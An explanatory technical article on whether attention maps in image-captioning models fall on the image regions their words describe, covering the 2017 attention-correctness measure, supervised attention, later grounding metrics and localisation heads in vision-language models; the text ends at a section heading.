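# Attention correctness in neural image captioning: whether attention maps fall on what the words describe

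## How a captioning model attends to an image, and what the 2017 paper asked

An image captioning model writes a sentence that describes a picture. Many captioning models since 2015 have used attention, which gives every location in the image a weight each time the model produces a word. The weights for one word add up to 1 and form an attention map when laid over the picture. If the model writes "dog" and the highest weights fall on the dog, people tend to say the model "looked at" the dog. At first, the evidence for this interpretation consisted of example pictures.

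In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2017) measured how closely a captioning model's attention matches what the words describe. They started with a captioning model from 2015 and computed how much of a word's attention weight falls inside the region that people had marked for that word, a share they named attention correctness. An ordinary captioning model did only modestly better than a map that spreads its weight evenly. They then trained the attention itself to do better.

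### The model, step by step

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) combined a convolutional network that encodes the image with a recurrent network that writes the caption one word at a time. Most earlier neural captioners compressed the whole image into a single vector, which can lose detail that a caption needs. Xu and colleagues kept a grid of vectors instead, so the recurrent network could draw on different parts of the image for different words.

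The grid comes from VGG, a 19-layer network already trained to classify photographs. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. By the layer that Xu and colleagues used, VGG has halved the resolution four times, which leaves 14 cells per side. Each of the 196 cells holds a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors are labelled a₁ to a₁₉₆. A cell nominally stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but its vector depends on a wider area that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' areas, which matters when a map seems to miss an object by a cell.

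The recurrent network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose hidden state hₜ is a vector that works as a running memory of the sentence. To produce word t, the model goes through four steps:

1. A small network f scores every cell against the previous hidden state: eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁).
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1: αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ). These 196 weights are the attention map.
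3. The weights blend the cells into one context vector: zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ.
4. The LSTM combines zₜ with the previous word and hₜ₋₁ to get hₜ, and from hₜ, zₜ and the previous word the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

With three cells scored 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all 196 cells had equal scores, each would get about half a percent of the weight. Liu and colleagues studied this "soft" version of the model. Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version, which picks a single cell at random, using the weights as probabilities.

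The model computes each attention map before it chooses the word that the map is supposed to explain. An example is the caption "A little boy playing with a yellow shovel", which Liu (2016) uses to illustrate the problem in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, the master's thesis behind the paper. Step 1 uses hₜ₋₁, so when the model computes the map that people later label "shovel", it could still go on to write "bucket". Nor does hₜ₋₁ include "yellow", because the LSTM takes in each word one step late. That word enters in step 4, after step 2 has set the weights. *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) computes the map from the current state hₜ, which does include the previous word, and reports better captions, but its map is still computed before the word it is supposed to explain.

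The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the words of a human caption. For each word wₜ, the loss is −log p(wₜ), which is small when the model gives that word a high probability. Training adjusts the attention weights only to make the right words more likely, and no annotation shows the model where the shovel is. Attention learned this way is called implicit attention, whereas supervised attention is also trained on target maps made from human annotations.

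For the soft model, Xu and colleagues also added a penalty, (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)² summed over the cells, which pushes each cell's total weight over the caption towards 1. A ten-word caption has only ten units of weight to share among 196 cells, so the totals cannot all reach 1, and in practice the penalty favours spreading the caption's total weight evenly across the cells. It contains no information about which words belong to which cells.

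Information from the image can also reach a word by routes that the current attention map doesn't show. Xu and colleagues set the LSTM's starting state from the average of all 196 vectors, and the hidden state can keep traces of every earlier context vector. So a model might write "shovel" partly because of image information it received several words earlier. They also multiplied the context vector by a learned factor between 0 and 1, again computed from hₜ₋₁, which can reduce the image's influence on any given word. The map doesn't show this reduction, because its weights always sum to 1. Liu leaves the factor out when restating the equations. Some words also need little from the image, such as "phone" after "talking on a cell", an example from Lu and colleagues.

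Most captions now come from vision-language models, which are transformers that take images and text as input and write text. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) traces the shift from recurrent networks to these models. The model receives the image as a sequence of patch vectors alongside the words, and a softmax still assigns each patch a weight for each generated word. The softmax also assigns weight to the text, so the patch weights must be rescaled to sum to 1.

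A transformer no longer produces a single attention map, because it has many layers, each with several attention heads that produce their own weights. To get a map for a phrase, *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) averages the weights over the heads and the phrase's tokens at each of five layers, then compares each layer's map with the true region. People still routinely plot such maps, though *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls existing diagnostic tools, including attention maps, "often disappointing as spatial explanations".

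### Why people read the maps as explanations

To draw a map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the 14 by 14 grid of weights sixteenfold, smoothed it with a Gaussian filter and laid the result over the photograph as patches of white. They published about two dozen of these maps, for captions about scenes such as a frisbee in a park, a dog on a hardwood floor and a stop sign by a road. They wrote that the alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition". They also argued that the maps were useful when a caption was wrong. One model produced "A woman holding a clock in her hand" for a photograph without a clock, and they said the map gave an intuition for why.

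There is a decent argument for this. The weights are part of the computation, unlike an explanation constructed afterwards, and a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to zₜ. But the argument only establishes what went into the context vector at that step, not whether the heavily weighted cells show the object. The only evidence for that was a selection of pictures, which can't tell a reader how often the maps miss. Xu and colleagues reported scores only for the captions.

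Plummer, Wang and colleagues had already pointed out in *Flickr30k Entities* (2015) that Xu and colleagues, like several other groups that matched parts of sentences to parts of images, never evaluated the quality of the matches directly. In late 2016, Lu and colleagues still described their own example maps in nearly the same words about human intuition, although they also scored the maps against object boxes.

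### The two questions

Liu and colleagues asked how far attention maps agree with human annotation, and whether a model with more human-like maps writes better captions.

The first question needs its own measurement because a model could write "shovel" correctly while placing most of that word's weight on the boy's face. Neither the loss nor a score based only on the finished caption would detect the error. Liu's thesis presents the remedy in a diagram, with the model's attention maps for the caption on one side and human judgment on the other. Comparing the two evaluates the model's attention, and using the human judgment in training supervises it.

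Only an experiment could show whether the answer to the second question is yes. Liu and colleagues expected a yes because a meaningful weighting of the image vectors should make the job of the later parts of the network easier. But it could also make that job harder, since the boy's hand and the sand around it are also evidence for a shovel, and a map confined to the shovel would discard some of that evidence.

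The project took shape in a seminar that Fei Sha taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. A preprint appeared in May 2016, and Chenxi Liu submitted the work the same year as a master's thesis in statistics under Alan Yuille. The version people usually cite, by Liu, Junhua Mao, Sha and Yuille, was published in February 2017 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. The thesis includes the measure, both forms of supervision and the main results. The conference paper adds a breakdown by object size and a comparison of caption scores at different levels of attention correctness.

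### A parallel study of where people look

At almost the same time, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) studied a similar question in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, but for models that answer questions such as "How many players are visible in the image?". They showed crowd workers a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. The sharpened regions form a human attention map. As a check, a second set of people answered from the partly sharpened images and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for the original images, so the maps had captured most of what people needed to answer. The collection covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of question and image.

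Das and colleagues then shrank the human and machine maps to 14 by 14, ranked the cells of each by weight and correlated the rankings. They chose ranks because a trivial change to the softmax can make a map sharper or flatter without changing the order of its cells.

| Map compared with a human map | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 |
| Best question-answering model | 0.264 |
| Generic saliency (predicts where eyes go, ignores the question) | 0.497 |
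| Another person | 0.623 |

So a map that ignores the question agreed with people better than the best model's attention did. Much of that agreement comes from a shared bias towards the centre of the picture, as an artificial map that simply favours the centre scored 0.458. When Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the centre map, generic saliency fell to −0.063 and the best model to 0.114. The model then agreed with people better than saliency did, but only weakly. The more accurate of the two systems they tested was also slightly closer to people, which hints at a link between human-like attention and performance, but two systems are too few to establish one. Das and colleagues called it "simply fortuitous" that training produces any sensible-looking attention maps, since nothing in the objective requires them.

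The studies use different human standards. Das and colleagues recorded which regions people needed to answer a question. Liu and colleagues used the outline of the thing a phrase names. Their standard concerns grounding, the link between a word and the part of the image it describes.

### The data and the caption scores

Measuring grounding requires images in which someone has matched phrases to regions. *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) introduced Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 photographs, mainly of people and animals, with five captions each. Plummer and colleagues added 275,775 bounding boxes to create Flickr30k Entities. Crowd workers first decided which noun phrases across an image's five captions referred to the same thing, then drew boxes around it, with one box per individual for phrases such as "three people". The phrases average 2.35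 words, and "a man in an orange hat" counts as two, "a man" and "an orange hat". Scenes and events such as "outside" or "parade" get no box. The boxes are rectangles, so they include some background along with the object.

COCO is larger and has finer outlines. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 images and traced 2.5 million individual objects; the masks that Liu and colleagues used cover 80 classes. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, gathered at least five captions per image. But nothing in COCO links the word "boy" in a caption to a particular mask of the class "person", so anyone who needs that link has to guess.

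The second question also requires a measure of caption quality, and the usual ones compare a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. BLEU, which began in machine translation, counts how many of the caption's word sequences also occur in the human captions, and penalises captions that are too short; BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) matches single words, counting shared stems and synonyms as matches, and rewards covering the human caption as well as avoiding extra words. CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) measures agreement with the consensus of the human captions, giving more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. Liu and colleagues reported BLEU and METEOR.

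None of the three takes the image as input. Sarto and colleagues compared such scores with expert ratings of captions and found rank correlations of 0.31 for BLEU-4, 0.42 for METEOR and 0.44 for CIDEr. The best recent measure reaches 0.58. For COCO, Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption per test image and scored it against the other five, which gave a BLEU-4 of 0.217. On the same test server, in a ranking that Lu and colleagues reproduce, the hard-attention model of 2015 scored 0.277. That higher score is unlikely to mean that the model described pictures better than people do, since its published captions include errors such as "A woman is holding a donut in his hand". A small rise in BLEU is therefore not enough evidence on its own that captions have improved.

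## Measuring whether attention falls on the right region

To compute attention correctness, Liu and colleagues took the marked regions from Flickr30k Entities and added up each word's attention weight inside the box.

### From a map to a score

For one phrase, the calculation has five steps:

1. Enlarge the 14 by 14 map to the 224 by 224 pixels of the image. A box whose edge cuts through a cell then gets only part of that cell's weight.
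2. Rescale the enlarged map so that its weights sum to 1 again.
3. For each word yₜ in the phrase, add up the weights inside the marked region Rₜ. The result is the word's attention correctness, AC(yₜ) = Σ α̂ₜᵢ, where the sum runs over the pixels i in Rₜ and α̂ₜᵢ is the rescaled weight of pixel i.
4. Take the highest score among the words as the score of the phrase.
5. Compare it with the uniform baseline, the score of a map that attends equally everywhere. This equals the region's share of the image area.

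Liu and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a 4 by 4 map. The box covers four cells with weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, so attention correctness is their sum, 0.54. Spreading attention evenly over all sixteen cells would put 4/16 = 0.25 in the box, and the map exceeds this uniform baseline by 0.29.

Step 4 takes the maximum because some words, such as "of" in "a group of people", have no obvious place in the image. The score for "people" can then represent the whole phrase.

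### Whose caption to score

Only phrases from human captions have boxes, but a captioning model writes its own sentences. Liu and colleagues got around this in two ways.

In the ground-truth caption setting, they fed the model a human caption word by word in place of its own output. This let them use all 14,566 noun phrases in the captions of 1,000 Flickr30k test images. They then dropped phrases that had no bounding box and phrases whose box filled the image, since any attention map scores 1 when the box covers the whole image.

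In the generated caption setting, the model wrote its own caption and a parser picked out the noun phrases. A phrase counted only if it appeared in exactly the same form in a human caption for that image. If the model writes "A dog jumping over a hurdle" and a person wrote "A cat jumping over a hurdle", only "a hurdle" counts. This left 909 phrases for the implicit model, fewer than one per image. The matches were reliable when checked manually.

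Human captions give sixteen times as many phrases, but they also test the model's attention on words it might not have generated. The model computes each map before it receives the next word. After "A boy is playing with", its attention may be on a dog when the human caption continues with "a yellow shovel". The map then counts as a miss, even if the model would have written "a dog". This mismatch doesn't arise with generated captions, where the map and the word come from the same run, so it probably accounts for some of the difference between the settings.

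### What the implicit model scored

The table gives average scores for implicit attention. For the rows on box size, Liu and colleagues split the phrases that both of their models matched into three equal groups. The gains were calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Phrases | Uniform baseline | Implicit attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.321 | 0.384 | 0.062 |
| Generated captions | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.121 |
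| Generated, small boxes | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.129 |
| Generated, medium boxes | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.164 |
| Generated, large boxes | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Implicit attention scores higher than an even spread in every row, which suggests that training on words alone teaches the model something about where things are. But the effect is modest. With human captions, about 62% of the weight falls outside the marked region, and on these averages a location inside gets only about 1.3 times the weight of one outside. For small boxes, the score is double the baseline, though three quarters of the weight still falls outside the box. Liu and colleagues wrote that the implicit models "still have room for improvement".

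The averages don't show how often the model attends to the right region. A score of 0.52 could come from a model that puts all its weight on the right region about half the time and misses it otherwise, or from one that always puts about half its weight there. Liu and colleagues plotted how the gains were distributed but did not report the share of phrases for which the map falls on the right region.

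Scores for implicit attention vary widely across the examples in Liu, Mao and colleagues (2017), *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning (Supplementary Material)*. "The water" scores 0.995 in one image and "sunglasses" scores 0.049 in another, while scores for "A man" range from 0.031 to 0.977. These scores are hard to interpret without the box sizes. If the sunglasses cover 1% of their image, 0.049 is almost five times the baseline, and if the water fills nearly the whole picture, 0.995 is close to the baseline.

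### Weak points of the measure

Raw scores rise with box size whatever the model does, as the baseline column of the table shows. Implicit attention scores 0.137 higher on generated captions than on human ones, but the baseline also scores 0.078 higher, because the phrases that the model gets right tend to have larger boxes. So more than half of the apparent improvement comes from larger boxes.

Subtracting the baseline helps, but scores for boxes of different sizes are still hard to compare. A phrase whose box covers 74% of the image can gain at most 0.26 over the baseline. Measured by this gain, the model attends best to medium-sized objects. Dividing the score by the baseline instead ranks small objects first, at 2.1 times the baseline, compared with 1.4 for medium and 1.1 for large. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain ranks large objects first, at 29%, compared with 26% for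 medium and 15% for small. Because the ranking depends on the correction, researchers who claim that a model grounds small objects better or worse than large ones need to state which correction they used.

Liu and colleagues defended their measure by comparing it with three standard distances between the attention map and a target map spread evenly over the box. L1 sums the absolute differences between the maps, L2 is based on squared differences, and KL divergence compares the maps as probability distributions. In the supplement, they report rank correlations with attention correctness of 0.989 for L1, 0.962 for L2 and 0.984 for KL across the phrases of the human captions.

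The high correlations show that the choice among these four measures hardly changes which phrases score well, but they aren't evidence that any of them measures grounding. All four compare the same map with the same box, and for a perfectly uniform map each depends only on the size of the box. A model that spread its attention evenly over every image would therefore give correlations of exactly 1.

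Taking the maximum over the words of a phrase also favours noisy maps over a uniform one. Suppose a box covers a quarter of the image, and each of a phrase's three words has a map with all its weight on one randomly chosen cell. Each word scores 0.25 on average, the same as the uniform baseline. But the chance that at least one of the three cells lands in the box is 1 − 0.75³, or 0.58, so the phrase scores 0.58 on average without any grounding. Real maps are smoother, and those of neighbouring words resemble each other, so the effect must be smaller in practice. Liu and colleagues say that averaging over the words leaves their main conclusion unchanged, but they don't give the averaged scores, and a gain of 0.062 is small enough for the choice between maximum and average to matter.

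The uniform baseline is also fairly easy to beat. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a fixed map that favours the centre, like the one Das and colleagues used, would probably beat it too. A tougher control would score the model's maps from a different image, taking the same maximum over words. This would keep the noise and any preference for the centre, and remove only the match between the word and the picture.

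The generated caption setting also scores only phrases that the model got right. If the model mentions a clock that isn't there, no human phrase matches and the map for "clock" is left out of the average, though errors like that are a main reason to look at attention maps. Requiring an exact match also favours stock phrases. Of the 119 examples in the supplement, about half are "a man", "people" or "a group of people". Two models can also be scored on different phrases. The supervised model had 901 matches, only 635 of which it shared with the implicit model.

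### Later models and stricter scores

Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning*, changed how the model computes the map. Where Xu and colleagues score each region against the sentence so far, they score every pair of a word and a region together:

p(w, r | h) ∝ exp s(w, r, h)

Here w is a word, r a region and h the state of the recurrent network. Apart from fixed bias terms for words and regions, the score s is the sum of three terms, which measure how well the word fits the sentence so far, how well the word fits the region, and how well the region fits the sentence so far. Summing the probabilities over all regions predicts the next word, and summing them over all words gives the attention map. The map therefore depends on which words are likely at that point in the sentence. A small network adapts the regions to each image by shifting and reshaping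 a box around each grid position.

Pedersoli and colleagues' model, trained on Flickr30k captions without any boxes, reached an attention correctness of 0.611 on its own captions, compared with 0.520 for Liu and colleagues' implicit model and 0.579 for their supervised one. A version trained on COCO reached 0.685. But Pedersoli and colleagues report no uniform baseline, and models that write different captions are scored on different phrases and boxes. On human captions, which are the same for every model, the lead over the implicit model shrinks to 0.402 against 0.384.

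Larger boxes could explain much of the lead on generated captions. Another possible explanation, more favorable to the model, is that a map built from words to which the model assigns high probability should fit the model's own next word better than it fits a word someone else chose. A uniform baseline for the matched phrases would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

*Grounded Video Description* (Zhou, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2018) counts hits and misses, whereas attention correctness gives partial credit. Its model, tested on Flickr30k images as well as video, attends to about 100 boxes proposed by an object detector. The box with the highest attention weight counts as a hit if its overlap with the human-annotated box exceeds 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

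The two approaches can give opposite results. If all the weight for "man" falls on the man's face, and the face takes up a tenth of his box, attention correctness is 1 but the overlap is 0.1, so the map counts as a miss.

Given human captions, a version of the model trained without boxes scored a hit 21.4% of the time on the Flickr30k test images, averaged over object types. The highest rate possible with the detector's proposals was 88.5%. The 2017 paper lacks this kind of hit rate, though this one comes from a different model.

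For generated captions, Zhou and colleagues defined two scores, both of which combine precision and recall in the usual way (their harmonic mean, called F1):

- **F1_all** requires the right word and a hit. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of object words in the generated captions, and recall is the number of hits divided by the number of object words in the human captions.
- **F1_loc** uses the same hits but divides only by the object words that the model got right, so a wrong or missing word costs nothing.

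Suppose a generated caption has three object words and the human caption has four. Two words match, and the model's attention falls on the right box for one of them. F1_all counts every object word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/4, and the score is 0.29. F1_loc counts only the two matched words, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and the score is 0.50.

On Flickr30k, the version trained without boxes scored 3.88 for F1_all and 11.7 for F1_loc, out of 100. The scores are low largely because of how they are averaged. Zhou and colleagues calculated each score separately for 480 object types, gave a zero to any type the model never mentioned, and then took the mean. Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision*, found that their own models mentioned only about 45% of the types, so the rest scored zero wherever the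 attention fell.

When Ma and colleagues averaged over captions instead of types, F1_loc for their model without box supervision rose from 11.83 to 31.83, and F1_all from 4.08 to 13.20, although the attention maps were identical. They also tried an unrealistically perfect detector, which gave the model the human boxes as its only regions, with features learned from the correct object words. F1_loc per caption reached 77.81, but F1_all averaged over types was only 20.82. So F1_all in its original form depends heavily on the range of words a model uses, and a low value is weak evidence about its attention.

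### Models with more than a thousand maps

All of these measures are designed for one attention map per word, but a vision-language model can have more than a thousand per word, so the result depends on which maps the researcher chooses.

Averaging the attention maps from all heads works badly. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that the average map in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, was sparse and noisy. But a few heads, which they called localisation heads, consistently attended to whatever the text described.

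The researchers found the localisation heads without using any bounding boxes. Across 1,000 image-phrase pairs, they kept the heads that gave at least a minimum share of their attention to the image rather than the text (0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5). For each pair, they then picked the ten remaining heads with the most compact attention, preferring one connected patch to many scattered ones. They chose the three heads picked most often as the localisation heads. To locate an object, they added up the smoothed attention maps of those three heads, kept the cells above the mean and drew a box around the largest patch.

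They tested this on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases such as "third from right" that single out one object in a photograph. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human box exceeded 0.5. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the choice of heads made an enormous difference:

| How the heads were chosen | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Most attention on the image | 23.9% |
| Most compact attention | 31.3% |
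| Both criteria, new heads for each image | 67.4% |
| Both criteria, same three heads throughout | 87.2% |

The best result is close to the 87.8% of Shikra-13B, which was trained specifically to locate objects. It shows that a few heads contain accurate location information. But it can't be compared with the 2017 paper's 0.520 to show progress in captioning, because here the model has read the entire phrase before the map is taken, unlike in captioning. Kang and colleagues also suggest that LLaVA may have seen box coordinates during training, in which case its attention isn't purely implicit.

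The model may not make full use of the location information in its localisation heads when it generates text. When Kang and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to state the coordinates of objects, its answers were correct 2.92% of the time, while boxes from those heads were correct 82.3% of the time. They suggest that the heads may give only indirect support during ordinary text generation.

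The same group identified one source of the noise in the other heads. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA gives high weight to the same few irrelevant patches, which they called visual attention sinks, whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Inside the model, these patches have extreme values in the same dimensions as the start-of-text marker, which language models are also known to attend to heavily although it has no meaning. A patch's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight, and the sinks contribute very little. Stopping the text from attending to them hardly changed performance, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered it significantly.

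Sinks can badly distort attention correctness. If sinks outside the box receive 0.4 of the weight on the image and the rest falls inside the box, the score is 0.6, even though nearly all the information the model uses from the image comes from the right region. Removing the sinks and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the score to 1 without changing the model. In the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5% of sinks lie in the background, but so do 82.9% of all patches, so sinks are only somewhat overrepresented there. A score for a current model is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the layers and heads used and the treatment of sinks. The heads should also be chosen using different images from those in the test.

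Picking a single good layer isn't enough either. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent open model, pointed to the object that a phrase described, and checks whether the model's attention was also high at that point. Even in the best layer, the map ranked the chosen point above a random location only 38% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A layer's attention map can therefore be worse than a random guess at showing where the model itself locates an object. This doesn't contradict the finding about localisation heads, because the test didn't single out individual heads.

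## Training attention on the right region, and whether captions improve

With implicit attention, the word error reaches the attention map only indirectly. If L is the word loss summed over the caption, its gradient with respect to the score of cell i is

∂L/∂eₜᵢ = αₜᵢ (aᵢ − zₜ) · ∂L/∂zₜ

Training therefore raises a cell's score if moving the context vector zₜ towards that cell's vector aᵢ would make the right words more likely, whether or not the cell shows what the word names. If the model can already predict the word without the context vector, ∂L/∂zₜ is close to zero, so a map in the wrong place gets almost no correction.

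### Why the maps drift

Ma and colleagues argue that recurrent models can easily name an object while attending to the wrong region, because the LSTM can use image information it took in several words earlier. It can also predict words from patterns in the training captions.

Timing is also a problem, because the model sets each map before it chooses the word. *Prophet Attention* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the 2017 paper's) calls the result "deviated focus". In its example, a model is describing a woman with a red umbrella. When it is about to write the umbrella's colour, its attention is still on the woman, and it writes "yellow". Two words later it writes "wearing", which describes the woman, while its attention is on the umbrella. The maps match the model's input words better than the words it generates. Such a model could score badly on attention correctness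 even if it attended to every object it mentioned, because it would do so a step or two late.

Ma and colleagues trained an extra layer, the localiser, which picks image regions from the word alone. On human captions it picked the right region 20.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the model's ordinary attention, so knowing the word before choosing a region improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. This probably understates the benefit of knowing the word, because the localiser is a single linear layer with no access to the rest of the sentence, and the training method pulls the ordinary attention towards the localiser's choices.

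### Supervising the map directly

Liu and colleagues added a second loss in 2017. For each word with a marked region, they built a target map βₜ whose weights sum to 1 and compared the model's map with it:

L_attn = −Σᵢ βₜᵢ log αₜᵢ

Words without a region, such as "is", add nothing to the attention loss. The total loss is the word loss plus λ times the attention loss, where λ sets the weight of the attention loss. The gradient of the attention loss with respect to a cell's score is αₜᵢ − βₜᵢ, so training corrects a misplaced map even when the word was easy to predict.

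Suppose an image has four cells and the object fills the first two, which makes the target (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

| Attention map | Attention loss | Attention correctness |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.386 | 0.50 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.799 | 0.90 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025) | 1.551 | 0.95 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.693, not zero, because the target is spread over two cells. The loss and the measure can rank maps differently. The map in the last row has 95% of its weight on the object but a higher loss than an even spread, because it puts almost no weight on one of the object's two cells. The loss trains a model to spread its attention evenly over the whole box, including any background in the corners, and it penalises a map that concentrates on a man's face when the box covers his whole body.

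For Flickr30k, the targets come directly from the boxes in Flickr30k Entities. Liu and colleagues gave every pixel inside the box a 1 and every pixel outside a 0, shrank the result to 14 by 14 and rescaled its values. They called this strong supervision.

COCO doesn't link its outlines to the words of a caption, so Liu and colleagues guessed the links. They compared each noun with each class name using word2vec, which represents words as vectors learned from a large collection of news text. If the cosine similarity exceeded 1/3, they added the outlines of that class to the noun's target, weighted by the similarity. "Boy" is close to "person", so the target for "boy" covers the people in the picture.

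This weak supervision makes some predictable mistakes. "Kitchen" is close to "spoon", but a model shouldn't attend to a spoon when it generates "kitchen". Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving every word on a list of scene names a uniform target. They had no fix for "A young girl and a woman preparing food in a kitchen", where "girl" and "woman" both match "person", so each word's target covers both people.

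### What supervision changed

Strong supervision raised attention correctness on the Flickr30k test images in every group of phrases:

| Phrases | Implicit attention | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.384 | 0.433 |
| Generated captions | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Generated, small boxes | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Generated, medium boxes | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| Generated, large boxes | 0.812 | 0.826 |

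The improvement is largest for small boxes, where evenly spread attention would score only 0.120. This is the most convincing part of the result, since a model can't produce this gain by spreading its attention more widely. With human captions, however, 57% of the attention weight falls outside the box even after training on boxes, probably in part because the model computes each map without the next word as input.

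The effect on the captions themselves was small. The table gives BLEU-4 multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Implicit, as published in 2015 | Implicit, reimplemented | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| COCO | 24.3 | 26.9 | 27.6 |

METEOR rose by 0.11 on Flickr30k and 0.32 on COCO. Liu and colleagues called the BLEU-4 gains significant, but they reported no repeated runs, so we can't tell from the table how much the scores vary by chance. Reimplementing the same 2015 model changed BLEU-4 by 1.0 and 2.6 points, more than supervision did on either dataset. The gains are all in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they are small enough that a lucky run could account for a good part of them.

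Their other evidence is a correlation. They split the Flickr30k test images into three equal groups by the implicit model's attention correctness on its own captions. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the high group, 26.1 in the middle group and 25.4 in the low group. They concluded that higher correctness means better captions.

The split doesn't control for object size, though. Raw correctness is much higher for large boxes, so the high group probably contains many photographs of one big subject, which may be easier to describe. Sorting the images by their gain over the uniform baseline would have reduced this problem. The comparison also left out images where no phrase in the generated caption matched a human one, which is presumably why even the low group beat the model's overall score of 20.1.

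### Whether better maps cause better captions

Ma and colleagues provide a better test, because they averaged each result over five training runs. They compared a model trained on words alone with one also trained on human-annotated boxes, using photographs (Flickr30k) and video (ActivityNet-Entities). F1_loc measures how often attention falls on the right box for object words the model got right.

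| Data and training | F1_loc | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, words only | 11.8 | 59.6 |
| Flickr30k, words and boxes | 22.8 | 61.1 |
| Flickr30k, cyclical | 13.5 | 61.4 |
| ActivityNet, words only | 12.0 | 45.9 |
| ActivityNet, words and boxes | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| ActivityNet, cyclical | 15.8 | 46.4 |

Training with boxes nearly doubled the grounding score on Flickr30k, and CIDEr rose by 1.5. On ActivityNet the grounding score more than doubled, but CIDEr fell by 0.9. If better grounding reliably produced better captions, such large gains in grounding should have raised CIDEr on both datasets. Ma and colleagues report only means, so these CIDEr differences might be noise. The model trained with boxes also had to classify the regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss.

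The cyclical rows come from their own method, which needs no boxes:

1. The model writes a caption as usual.
2. The localiser takes each word it wrote and picks out image regions for that word alone.
3. The same decoder has to reconstruct the human caption from those regions.

Steps 1 and 3 share parameters, so what the decoder learns in step 3 also shapes its ordinary attention. The localiser isn't needed after training. This method improved grounding far less than boxes did, but its captions scored slightly higher on both datasets. When ten people compared the attended regions word by word, they preferred the cyclical model for 28.1% of words and the baseline for 24.8%, and found the two about equal for the rest.

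The runs with an unrealistically perfect object detector show even more clearly that larger grounding gains need not produce better captions. Supervision with boxes raised F1_loc per caption from 77.8 to 90.8, but CIDEr only from 76.3 to 76.5. Cyclical training reached a lower F1_loc, 81.6, but a higher CIDEr, 80.2. More accurate attention is therefore unlikely to fully explain the effect of cyclical training on captions.

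Ma and colleagues also tried supervising attention more directly, with a loss that pushed it to match the localiser's regions. In a single run, F1_loc was 11.3, against 11.9 for the baseline, and the captions were about as good as before. Ma and colleagues suspect that the localiser's regions are too noisy early in training, so the decoder learns to write without relying on the attended region. When they increased the weight of this loss, grounding got worse, and F1_all, which also counts wrong and missing words, fell from 4.18 to 3.2. Training took 1.5 times as long, but the captions still reached similar quality, so a captioning model can evidently compensate for bad attention.

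*Prophet Attention* had more success with targets that the model generates itself. The model first generates a whole caption. A second recurrent network then processes that caption in both directions, giving the attention function access to the word it should locate. For a noun phrase such as "a black shirt", the target averages the maps of all the words in the phrase, since "black" alone could equally refer to black trousers. The training loss pulls the ordinary map towards this target and skips words like "of". At test time the model uses ordinary attention, without access to later words.

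The method raised F1_loc on Flickr30k from 12.1 to 15.3 and CIDEr from 57.0 to 60.8 when added to Up-Down, a widely used captioning model that attends to detected objects. On COCO, CIDEr rose from 123.5 to 129.0. These results are the strongest support for the view that grounding and captions improve together. But the method also trains the model to produce each human caption a second time, using the target maps, and this extra training could improve the captions by itself.

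Grounding and captions were both best when the attention loss had a weight of 0.1, and both were worse at 0.2. At 0.3, F1_loc fell to 8.2, a third below the model without the method, while CIDEr was 57.1, within a tenth of a point of that model's score. A version with no attention scored 54.0. Attention therefore added about three points of CIDEr for this model on Flickr30k, which leaves limited room for better-placed attention to improve captions, at least by this measure.

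### Evidence from gaze and from random regions

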